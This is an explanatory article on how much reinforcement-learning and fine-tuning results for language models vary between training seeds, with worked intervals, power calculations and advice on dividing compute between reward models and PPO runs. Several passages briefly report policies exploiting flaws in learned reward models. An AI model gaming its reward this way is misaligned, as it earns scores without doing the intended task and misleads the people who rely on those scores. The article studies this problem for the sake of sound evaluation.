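Many GRPO papers from 2026 include an appendix with results from three seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds is often between 0.5 and 1.5 points, enough to reverse a small improvement but not a large one. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports the scores for each seed, which show such a reversal. It compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The numbers below are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

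| Seed | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@256 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 42 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 47.8 | 52.2 |
| 123 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 44.4 | 46.7 |

On pass@1, Cue-GRPO would look better by a full point if only seed 42 had been run, and worse by half a point if only seed 123 had been run. On pass@256, Cue-GRPO scores higher with every seed. The individual scores vary more on this measure, but the gap between the methods is also larger, and both methods happened to do best with seed 42.

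Seed 42 was also the main experiment, and it shows the new method's largest advantage on both measures. The original run also did best in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), answering 69.2% of trivia questions correctly, while two repeats of its last training stage reached 67.7% and 67.2%. One run in three has to be the best, so these results don't prove selection, and Hsu and colleagues' original run was the middle one of three. Still, researchers usually develop a method while looking at the results of one run, and they are more likely to write the paper if those results are flattering.

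If the difference between two methods is large enough, the choice of seed hardly affects which one scores higher. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports total accuracies of 57.9%, 58.1% and 58.6% on visual Sudoku puzzles over three seeds. On one group of puzzles, its method beat a rival by 17.6 points, while the method's own scores stayed within 1.2 points of each other across seeds. In *DAGent* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter research agent, no single seed reversed the order of the two main methods on any of three benchmarks.

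How far apart repeated runs land can depend more on the measure than on the algorithm. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, less than 1% of the average. Response length varied more between runs, averaging 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076, or almost 12%. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

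Results seem to vary somewhat more between runs when the model is smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds at each size, and found standard deviations of up to about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion. This difference is modest, and the starting checkpoint can matter more. *PRIOR* (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO from two checkpoints that differed in their supervised fine-tuning data. The standard deviation over three seeds was 0.19 points from one checkpoint and 1.08 points from the other.

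Even that contrast may be partly luck, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If two sets of three runs came from the same bell curve, one set's standard deviation would be at least 5.7 times the other's about 6% of the time. A very small spread over three seeds is therefore weak evidence that the next run will land as close to the others.

The table below lists the main language-model results on accuracy, pass rate or a similar score. Where a source gives only individual scores, the standard deviation is calculated from them.

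| Study | Algorithm | Parameters | Runs | What changed | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raoof and colleagues | RLOO | 8 billion | 3 | Saved step; learning rate in one run | SD 0.8 and 1.0 points |
| Khatri and colleagues | ScaleRL | 8 billion | 3 | Independent runs | ±2 points on the fitted ceiling |
| Hsu and colleagues | GRPO | 4 billion | 3 | Order of training questions | SD 0.5 points |
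| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | GRPO | 7 billion | 3 | Training seed | SD 0.6 (pass@1) and 2.3 (pass@256) |
| *QLPO* | GRPO | 7 and 3 billion | 3 each | Training seed | SD 0.5 and 0.7 points |
| *PRIOR* | GRPO | 7 billion | 3 per checkpoint | Training seed | SD 0.2 and 1.1 points |
| *DAGent* | GRPO and a variant | 8 billion | 3 each | Data order and adapter weights | SD below 1.6 points |

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests how well AI coding agents can improve a 4-billion-parameter model, reports some larger figures. Most of its standard deviations over three training seeds are between one and three points, but one is 6.9 points, on a coding benchmark where the average result was only 1.2 points below the untrained model's score. The study compares agents, not reinforcement learning algorithms, so it is only loose evidence about GRPO or PPO.

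### The same problem in supervised fine-tuning

The results of supervised fine-tuning also depend on the seed, even though it uses no sampled responses and no reward. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on harmless question-and-answer data, repeating each run with five seeds, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over the data fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

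Part of that gap comes from randomly sampling responses. If all five models had the same true rate of about 78%, sampling 440 responses from each would typically produce a gap of up to 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest. The observed gap was about twice that. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek fine-tuning, likewise found that training variation was roughly twice as large as the error researchers usually report. But every model that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on the original data became more harmful than its base model, whatever the seed. A single run would therefore have shown the direction of the effect correctly, but its size only roughly.

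### Why GRPO's figures may not fit PPO with a reward model

Very little of this evidence comes from PPO against a learned reward model. The exceptions are Huang and colleagues' twelve policies and smaller sets of three or four runs, such as those of Coste and colleagues. There are several reasons to expect the spread in this setting to differ from that of GRPO, so the GRPO standard deviations of half a point or one point may not be a good guide for planning a comparison of reward models.

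The most important factor is the reward itself. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem gives no points for leaving out spaces, but a learned reward model may, and some runs can then produce working policies while others produce broken ones. If the few seeds tested all turn out the same way, the recipe will look very stable. Checkable rewards remove many of these exploits but don't guarantee stability, and Raoof and colleagues' main run still collapsed late in training.

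The measurements differ too. GRPO papers mostly report accuracy, which is close to what the training rewarded, while RLHF studies often report a judge's preference, which also depends on style and length. If response length varies between PPO runs as much as it did in *QLPO*, two policies that write equally good summaries could have different win rates because one writes longer summaries.

Training length may also affect the spread. The GRPO runs in *PRIOR* lasted 32 updates, while Huang and colleagues' PPO runs went through about 2,000 batches. A longer run gives small differences more time to grow and the policy more chances to find an exploit. PPO also trains a value model, which GRPO and RLOO do without. This model can develop differently from run to run, but a good one makes each update less noisy, so it could widen or narrow the spread overall.

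## What a mean of three runs can establish

We lack a reliable figure for the spread of PPO runs, but we can calculate how much averaging helps for any given spread. Suppose that runs with one reward model have a true mean score $\mu$ and a true standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each run is independent of the others. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of three scores has a variance of $3\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by 3 divides the variance by 9, which leaves $\sigma^2/3$. The standard deviation of the mean, known as the standard error, is therefore

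$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for $n$ runs. With three runs it is $0.58\,\sigma$, so averaging removes about 42% of a single run's error. Further runs help less and less. Halving the error of a three-run mean takes twelve runs.

### Intervals for three runs

In practice nobody knows $\sigma$, so researchers estimate it from the same runs:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

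If we knew $\sigma$, a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean would contain $\mu$ 95% of the time. But $s$ often comes out far too small with three runs, and a range based on it would then be too narrow. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which is 4.303 for three runs. The 95% interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.303\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}} = \bar{x} \pm 2.48\,s.$$

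Comparing two reward models requires an interval for the difference between their means. If runs with both reward models have the same spread, we can pool the two estimates into $s_p^2 = (s_A^2+s_B^2)/2$. The pooled estimate uses six runs, so it is more reliable, and the multiplier falls to 2.776:

$$(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) \pm 2.776\,s_p\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}} = (\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) \pm 2.27\,s_p.$$

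| Runs per reward model | 95% interval for one mean | 95% interval for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 8.98 $s$ | ± 4.30 $s_p$ |
| 3 | ± 2.48 $s$ | ± 2.27 $s_p$ |
| 5 | ± 1.24 $s$ | ± 1.46 $s_p$ |
| 10 | ± 0.72 $s$ | ± 0.94 $s_p$ |
| 20 | ± 0.47 $s$ | ± 0.64 $s_p$ |

A third run helps a lot, mainly because two runs give almost no information about the spread. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits, shows a similar pattern in real training runs. Its average interval narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. Three seeds were still too few to establish how the methods ranked.

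Many papers report a mean with one standard deviation or one standard error, which readers may mistake for a 95% interval. With three runs whose scores follow a normal distribution, a band of one standard error on either side of the mean contains the true mean only 58% of the time, and a band of one standard deviation contains it 77% of the time.

Three runs can settle a question if the spread is small enough. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model to write code ended at 61.7% and 61.6%, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2 points over three seeds. The interval for the difference is 0.1 ± 0.9 points, so any real difference is probably no larger than about a point.

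### How often the better reward model loses

Suppose reward model A truly leads to an average gold reward of 1.2 and reward model B to 1.0, and that single runs of each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The true gap then equals one standard deviation. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because both runs contribute their own variance. If $\delta$ is the true gap and outcomes follow a bell curve, the chance that the worse reward model gets the higher mean is

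$$P(\text{wrong ranking}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a gap of one standard deviation this gives about 24% with one run each and 11% with three.

| True gap | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 $\sigma$ | 36% | 27% | 21% | 13% |
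| 1 $\sigma$ | 24% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 $\sigma$ | 8% | 0.7% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Three runs therefore help most when the gap between the two reward models is about as large as the spread between runs. If the gap is much smaller, the ranking stays unreliable, and if it is much larger, one run is usually enough to rank them correctly. If the two models are equally good, each has an even chance of ranking first, however many runs there are.

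More runs make us surer which reward model is better on average, but they don't make the policies more alike. In the example, a new policy trained on A will still score below a new policy trained on B 24% of the time, even if a hundred earlier runs have established that A is better.

Ranking two reward models correctly is also much easier than showing that the ranking is correct. With three runs each and a true gap of one standard deviation, the better model has the higher mean 89% of the time, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero only about 16% of the time. The true gap has to be about 3.1 standard deviations for the interval to have an 80% chance of excluding zero.

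A clean sweep, in which all three policies from A beat all three from B, is weaker evidence than it looks. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into three for A and three for B. One is a clean sweep for A and another is a clean sweep for B, so two equally good reward models would produce a clean sweep 10% of the time.

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) calculated the risk of a wrong ranking for agents that operate websites. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to correct specific mistakes, using supervised fine-tuning for some and a mixture of GRPO and imitation for others. On the least reliable corrections, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs. With that much spread, comparing single runs would make a real improvement of 7.7 points look like a loss 33 to 44% of the time, and a real improvement of 20 points look like a loss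 25 to 34% of the time. The 7.7 points came from a published result, but Sahu and Pandey measured the spread only on their own tasks.

### Three seeds of a Greek fine-tune

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They used supervised fine-tuning, not PPO, to teach a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy barely changed, so they built five more training sets, and for a while they interpreted the small differences between the results. Then they ran one recipe with three seeds, which changed only the adapters' starting weights and the data order.

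| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The three average scores have a mean of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The standard error is $4.4/\sqrt{3} = 2.5$, so the 95% interval for the mean is

$$73.8 \pm 4.303 \times 2.5 \approx 73.8 \pm 10.9,$$

or 62.9 to 84.7. The model scored 77.2 before fine-tuning, which is well inside this interval. Three runs cannot show whether the recipe made the model less accurate on average, even though all three scored below the original. The range for the next run is wider still, because it has to cover the scatter of a single run as well as the uncertainty of the mean. It is 73.8 ± 21.8.

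Three runs also give a very uncertain estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% confidence interval extends from about half of $s$ to more than six times $s$, which here is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then calculated how many seeds they would have needed. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, each recipe needs about

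$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma = 4.4$, this gives 11 seeds per recipe for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could not afford either. These numbers also take the estimated standard deviation as correct. At the lower end of its interval, 3 seeds would be enough for the 6.3-point effect, and at the upper end it would take about 400.

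The individual scores may not follow a bell curve. Two runs scored within 0.2 points of each other, while the third did much worse on logic and often failed to give its answer in the requested format. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one accuracy effect that stood out from the noise, but they needed 15 training runs to find it. Six runs used only examples with written-out reasoning and averaged 73.6. The other nine went on to a second phase that added ordinary conversations, and they averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only run scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairs between the two groups, and a test that reshuffles the labels gives $p = 0.0008$. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared only runs with the same version, very few comparisons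 remained and the p-value rose to 0.125.

### Failures and clusters

An occasional failure is easy to miss. If a recipe fails in one run out of ten, the chance that three runs all go well is

$$0.9^3 = 0.73.$$

If a training recipe fails in 10% of runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Three good runs rule out very little, since even a recipe that fails 63% of the time has a 5% chance of producing three good runs in a row.

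Rare failures can also distort the comparison of two reward models. Suppose both reward models usually produce policies with a win rate of 60%, but one run in ten ends at 10%. The true mean is 55% for both. With three runs each, there is about a 40% chance that one reward model has at least one failed run and the other has none. The gap between the means is then at least 17 points, although the reward models are equally good. If neither has a failed run, both means are 60%, the standard deviations are small, and the results look more reliable than they are.

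When failures are common, the mean may not describe any run. Sahu and Pandey trained their agent to click a particular filter on a job site and measured how often it did so on new attempts. Five runs gave rates of 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76. Their mean is 0.53, but no run was within 0.2 of it. Ten runs of the same correction seemed to form two clusters, one near 0.09 and one near 0.80. A statistical test for more than one cluster gave $p = 0.38$ with five runs and $p = 0.07$ with ten, so even ten runs leave some doubt that the clusters are real. In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported 0 successes in 14 attempts and concluded that training could not teach this click. Later runs showed that the zero was one poor outcome of a training procedure that often works.

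Other reinforcement learning experiments have found similar patterns. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports training simulated robots with 40 seeds per task. On a walking task, several runs failed to learn early on and most of these never recovered, while the remaining runs performed fairly similarly. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes 8-billion-parameter agents trained with GRPO, whose runs seemed to end either collapsed or with very good results. The paper presents this split as a hypothesis because it has only six runs.

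If one of three runs fails, the mean should still include it. Researchers who study rats in mazes sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, because certain genes are known to cause poor performance. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has no comparable knowledge that would easily justify removing a run. If PPO collapses in a third of its runs with some reward model, anyone who uses that reward model has to take those failures into account.

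Some training collapses happen regardless of the seed. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds at several learning rates. Whenever training collapsed, it did so in the same batch for all three seeds, and their average rewards before that point agreed to within 0.02. At lower learning rates, all three seeds remained stable for 500 steps. A single run would have correctly shown whether training collapsed, but the repeats were needed to show that the seed made no difference.

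### Using the same seeds for both reward models

Researchers often train with the same seeds on both sides, say 1, 2 and 3, and then compare the policies seed by seed. This is called pairing. It helps if a seed that is lucky for reward model A also tends to be lucky for reward model B, because the shared luck cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores for the same seed, and both have variance $\sigma^2$, then

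$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

Pairing leaves the variance unchanged when $\rho = 0$ and reduces it to a tenth when $\rho = 0.9$, in which case three pairs are as precise as 30 independent runs per reward model. A negative correlation increases the variance.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared versions of a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. In each version, a government learns its tax policy. The two versions' results were highly correlated across seeds, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 for average income and wealth inequality. In one set of runs, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027, which excludes zero, while treating the runs as independent gave −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma suggests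 that each seed led the government towards one of a few tax regimes, and that adding basic income rarely changed which one.

PPO runs against two reward models probably share less random variation, because even with the same seed the policies begin to diverge at the first update. The reward models may also have different flaws, so a seed that leads the policy to an exploit in one need not lead it to an exploit in the other.

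Sahu and Pandey drew three separate batches of training data and trained on each with the same eight seeds. The seed explained at most about 10% of the variance in their results, even though the recipe never changed. If $\rho$ is 0.1, pairing by seed reduces the variance of a difference by only 10%. The choice of training data mattered more, explaining 48% of the variance on the hardest task and roughly 16 to 22% on the other two. Giving both reward models the same training prompts may therefore help more than giving them the same seed. This evidence is indirect because the agents trained on recorded attempts, not with PPO.

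With only three seeds, pairing also raises the multiplier from 2.776 back to 4.303, because the analysis uses three differences instead of six scores. For a given true spread, the paired interval is narrower only if $\rho$ is above about 0.58.

In the earlier comparison of GRPO and Cue-GRPO on competition maths, pairing runs by seed narrowed one interval and widened another. For the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, the correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.97, and pairing narrowed the interval for Cue-GRPO's advantage from 3.4 ± 6.3 points to 3.4 ± 2.6. For the share solved in a single attempt, the correlation was almost exactly −1, and pairing widened the interval from 0.1 ± 1.0 points to 0.1 ± 1.9.

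These correlations come from the same six policies, and neither is a reliable estimate of $\rho$. Three pairs of unrelated scores have a correlation stronger than 0.97, positive or negative, about 16% of the time. Researchers therefore need to choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever interval excludes zero.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

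Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five training runs on the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Both sets used the same algorithm, DDPG, and the same code, yet the difference between them was statistically significant ($p = 0.031$).

A test at the 5% level will find a difference between two identical algorithms one time in twenty, even if its assumptions hold. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, found a false difference slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed scores, did so about 10% of the time. A small sample represents the full range of outcomes poorly, and with three runs there are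 only ten different samples to draw. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains how to use power analysis to choose the number of runs before the main experiment. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and the paper gives 80% as the usual target.

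The first step is a small pilot study to estimate the spread between runs. Colas and colleagues ran two variants of DDPG five times each and got mean returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave $p = 0.1$, so the gap of 1,382 was not significant. They then calculated that, if the true gap was 1,382, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five runs per variant and 19% with ten. With ten runs each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value was 0.0037.

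In that example, the gap to detect was the one measured in the pilot. This is risky, because a pilot can exaggerate the gap by chance and make a small experiment look sufficient. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends starting from the smallest improvement that would matter. For a comparison of reward models, that could be the smallest gain that would justify switching models.

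For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per reward model is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, uses a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. With that standard deviation, detecting a gap of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes 99. Sahu and Pandey needed about 46 runs each to separate their two least reliable corrections, which differed by 18 points. The formula somewhat underestimates the number of runs when that number is small. For a gap of two standard deviations, it gives 4 runs, but the t-test requires 6.

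The $\sigma$ in this formula has to be the standard deviation between separate training runs. Verma warns against replacing it with the variation between checkpoints of one run or with the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions. He also notes that reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs. In his experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7.

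Power analysis needs a good estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot often underestimates it. Colas and colleagues show a case where the estimate from five runs is 40% too low, which would lead a researcher to plan for 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation calls for. For language models, estimating $\sigma$ from 20 PPO runs would usually take more compute than the comparison itself.

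Pooling the run-to-run spread across reward models gives a more precise estimate of $\sigma$ without more runs per model. Ten reward models with three runs each provide 20 degrees of freedom, compared with two from a single set of three runs. The 95% interval for $\sigma$ narrows to between 0.76 and 1.44 times the estimate, and the interval for the difference between two reward models shrinks from ± 2.27 to ± 1.70 pooled standard deviations. This works only if the spread is about the same for all the reward models. If one of them sometimes leads to over-optimisation, the pooled estimate will be too high for the others and too low for that one, which hides its instability.

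Repeated policy runs also leave out the variation that comes from training the reward model again.

The mean of three runs has a standard error 42% lower than that of a single run. Three runs also provide an estimate of the spread between runs, which a single run cannot, but that estimate is poor. If outcomes are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time, and a researcher who relied on such a low estimate would plan for less than a quarter of the runs needed. Three runs are most useful when the gap being measured is several times larger than any plausible spread, or when the scores disagree so much that one run would clearly have been misleading.

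## What counts as a repeat: policy runs, reward model trainings and test prompts

Averaging over PPO runs accounts for randomness within PPO, but the steps before and after it are also subject to chance. Before PPO, researchers collect one set of preference pairs and train a reward model on it with one seed. Afterwards, they sample responses from the policy and pass them to a judge. They can repeat any of these steps, and what they can conclude depends on which step they repeat.

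### The claim each repeat supports

| What researchers repeat | What stays fixed | What they learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | The responses | How consistent the judge is |
| Sampling and judging responses | The trained policy | How that policy behaves |
| PPO and everything after it | The reward model | PPO against that reward model |
| Reward model training and everything after it | The preference data | The training method on that dataset |
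| Data collection and everything after it | The way of collecting data | The method on data of that kind |

A developer who plans to train an assistant against one published reward model needs to know how PPO turns out with that checkpoint (that exact set of saved weights). Three PPO runs against that checkpoint are the right kind of repeat for this.

Research papers often claim that a new method, such as a different loss function or a cleaner dataset, gives better reward models. Suppose researchers train one reward model with the old method and one with the new method, then run PPO three times against each. If the new method's reward model happened to turn out well, all three of its policies benefit. The comparison can show which reward model is better, but not which method is better, because it includes only one reward model from each. To compare the methods, the researchers have to train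 several reward models with each and run PPO against all of them.

Any conclusion also depends on what was the same in every repeat. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model changed when they started from a different initial policy.

It is not always clear which level a study repeated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared computationally efficient ways of building a group of three reward models, and repeated their PPO experiments five times with different seeds. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, a design that gives each reward model its own adapter scored 4.35 ± 0.12, and one in which the reward models share everything except the last layer scored 4.20 ± 0.10. Zhang and colleagues do not specify in the main text whether they trained new reward models for each repeat.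 The scores are evidence about the two designs if they did, but only about two particular groups of reward models if they didn't.

An ensemble is not a set of repeats either. If a policy trains on the mean score of five reward models, the result is still one policy and one final score.

### How the variances add up

Suppose researchers train $m$ reward models with the same method and run PPO $n$ times against each. We can write the score of run $j$ on reward model $i$ as

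$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's true average and $a_i$ is the amount by which reward model $i$ raises or lowers the score. The other two terms are the luck of the individual PPO run, $b_{ij}$, and evaluation noise, $e_{ij}$. If these terms are independent, the mean of all $mn$ scores has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{mn} + \text{evaluation noise}.$$

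The reward model's variance is divided only by $m$, because all $n$ runs against a reward model share the same $a_i$, which averaging those runs does not change.

Let both standard deviations be 1 and ignore evaluation noise. One reward model with three PPO runs gives a variance of $1 + 1/3 = 1.33$. Three reward models with one run each give $1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67$. Both designs use three PPO runs, but the variance is half as large when each run has its own reward model. Adding runs on a single reward model cannot bring the variance below 1.

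Another way to see this is to count how many independent repeats the runs are worth. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula from survey statistics for judges whose errors are correlated, and the same formula applies to runs that share a reward model. If the correlation between two such runs is $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}+\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}}.$$

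In the example, $\rho$ is 0.5, so three runs on one reward model count as 1.5 independent repeats of the whole method, and a hundred runs count as 1.98.

The usual error bar doesn't show this problem because it reflects only the variation between PPO runs. For example, two equally good methods might each have one reward model and three PPO runs, with a standard deviation of 1 between reward models and 1 between runs on the same reward model. A t-test that treats the six scores as independent would then find a significant difference at the 5% level about 24% of the time.

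Collecting new preference data adds another level of repetition. If researchers collect $d$ datasets and train $m$ reward models on each, the variance gains a term $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{data}}/d$, and the other terms are divided by $d$. For Sahu and Pandey's website agents, the sample of training data mattered more than the seed, which is a reason to measure this term for preference data too.

### Dividing a fixed budget

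Each additional reward model uses up money that could pay for more PPO runs. Let $c_{\mathrm{RM}}$ be the cost of training one reward model and $c_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ the cost of one PPO run. With $n$ runs per reward model, a budget $B$ pays for $m = B/(c_{\mathrm{RM}} + n\,c_{\mathrm{PPO}})$ reward models. If we put this into the variance formula and leave out evaluation noise, we get

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{n}\right)\left(c_{\mathrm{RM}} + n\,c_{\mathrm{PPO}}\right).$$

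When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on $n$. The term $n\,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}\,c_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ grows with $n$, and the term $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}\,c_{\mathrm{RM}}/n$ shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{RM}}}{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}}}.$$

The best number of runs per reward model does not depend on the budget, so researchers with more money should train more reward models and keep the number of runs on each the same.

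If the two costs are equal and the two standard deviations are equal, $n^*$ is 1. Suppose the budget is 12 units, each reward model and each PPO run costs one unit, and both standard deviations are 1:

| Reward models | PPO runs on each | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.09 |

The number of runs must be whole, and comparing $n=1$ with $n=2$ shows that a second run per reward model is worthwhile only if $n^*$ is above $\sqrt{2}$. If the standard deviations are equal, this means that training a reward model would have to take more than twice as much compute as a PPO run. PPO often takes more compute than reward model training, so one run per reward model will often be the best choice.

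More PPO runs per reward model make sense if each reward model needs its own newly labelled data. If labelling and training together cost 16 times as much as a PPO run, and the standard deviations are equal, four runs per reward model are best. More runs also make sense if PPO adds much more random variation than reward model training does. If the costs are equal and the PPO standard deviation is three times that of the reward models, the best number of runs is $n^* = 3$.

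With one run per reward model, researchers can still calculate a correct standard error from the $m$ scores, because the scatter between them includes both sources of chance. However, they can't tell how much of the scatter comes from each source. Huang and colleagues used this design, with four seeds per model size.

Separating the variance due to PPO from the variance due to reward model training requires at least two PPO runs on each of several reward models. With two runs per reward model, half the average squared difference between the paired runs estimates $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}$. The variance between the reward models' two-run means estimates $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}} + \sigma^2_{\mathrm{PPO}}/2$, so subtracting half of the first estimate gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{RM}}$. With only a few reward models, this estimate is very rough and can be negative.

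### Reward models that differ only in their seed

If reward models trained with different seeds were nearly identical, $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ would be close to zero and one checkpoint would be enough. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how similar they are. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the pretraining seed between copies, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

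The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on validation data. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points across all tasks and sizes.

The differences appeared when Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models to choose between responses. In best-of-n selection, a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, so if two reward models pick different responses from the same set, PPO's randomness cannot be the cause. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same Reddit summary.

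| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 62% | 25% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The reward models also scored the chosen summaries differently. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above a typical summary. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by those with other pretraining seeds. Some gap is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 imperfect scores is probably too high. But the gap is more than twice as large for models with a different pretraining seed, so models that share a pretraining run also share many errors.

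Most developers start from a single pretrained model, so their repeated reward model trainings can differ only in the fine-tuning seed. The resulting reward models are more alike than ones with separate pretraining, and the spread between them covers only part of the variation the whole procedure can produce.

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. Every 2,000 steps, they took five responses per prompt from the Reddit summariser and compared how different reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. A policy therefore moves towards responses on which its own reward model and the others disagree.

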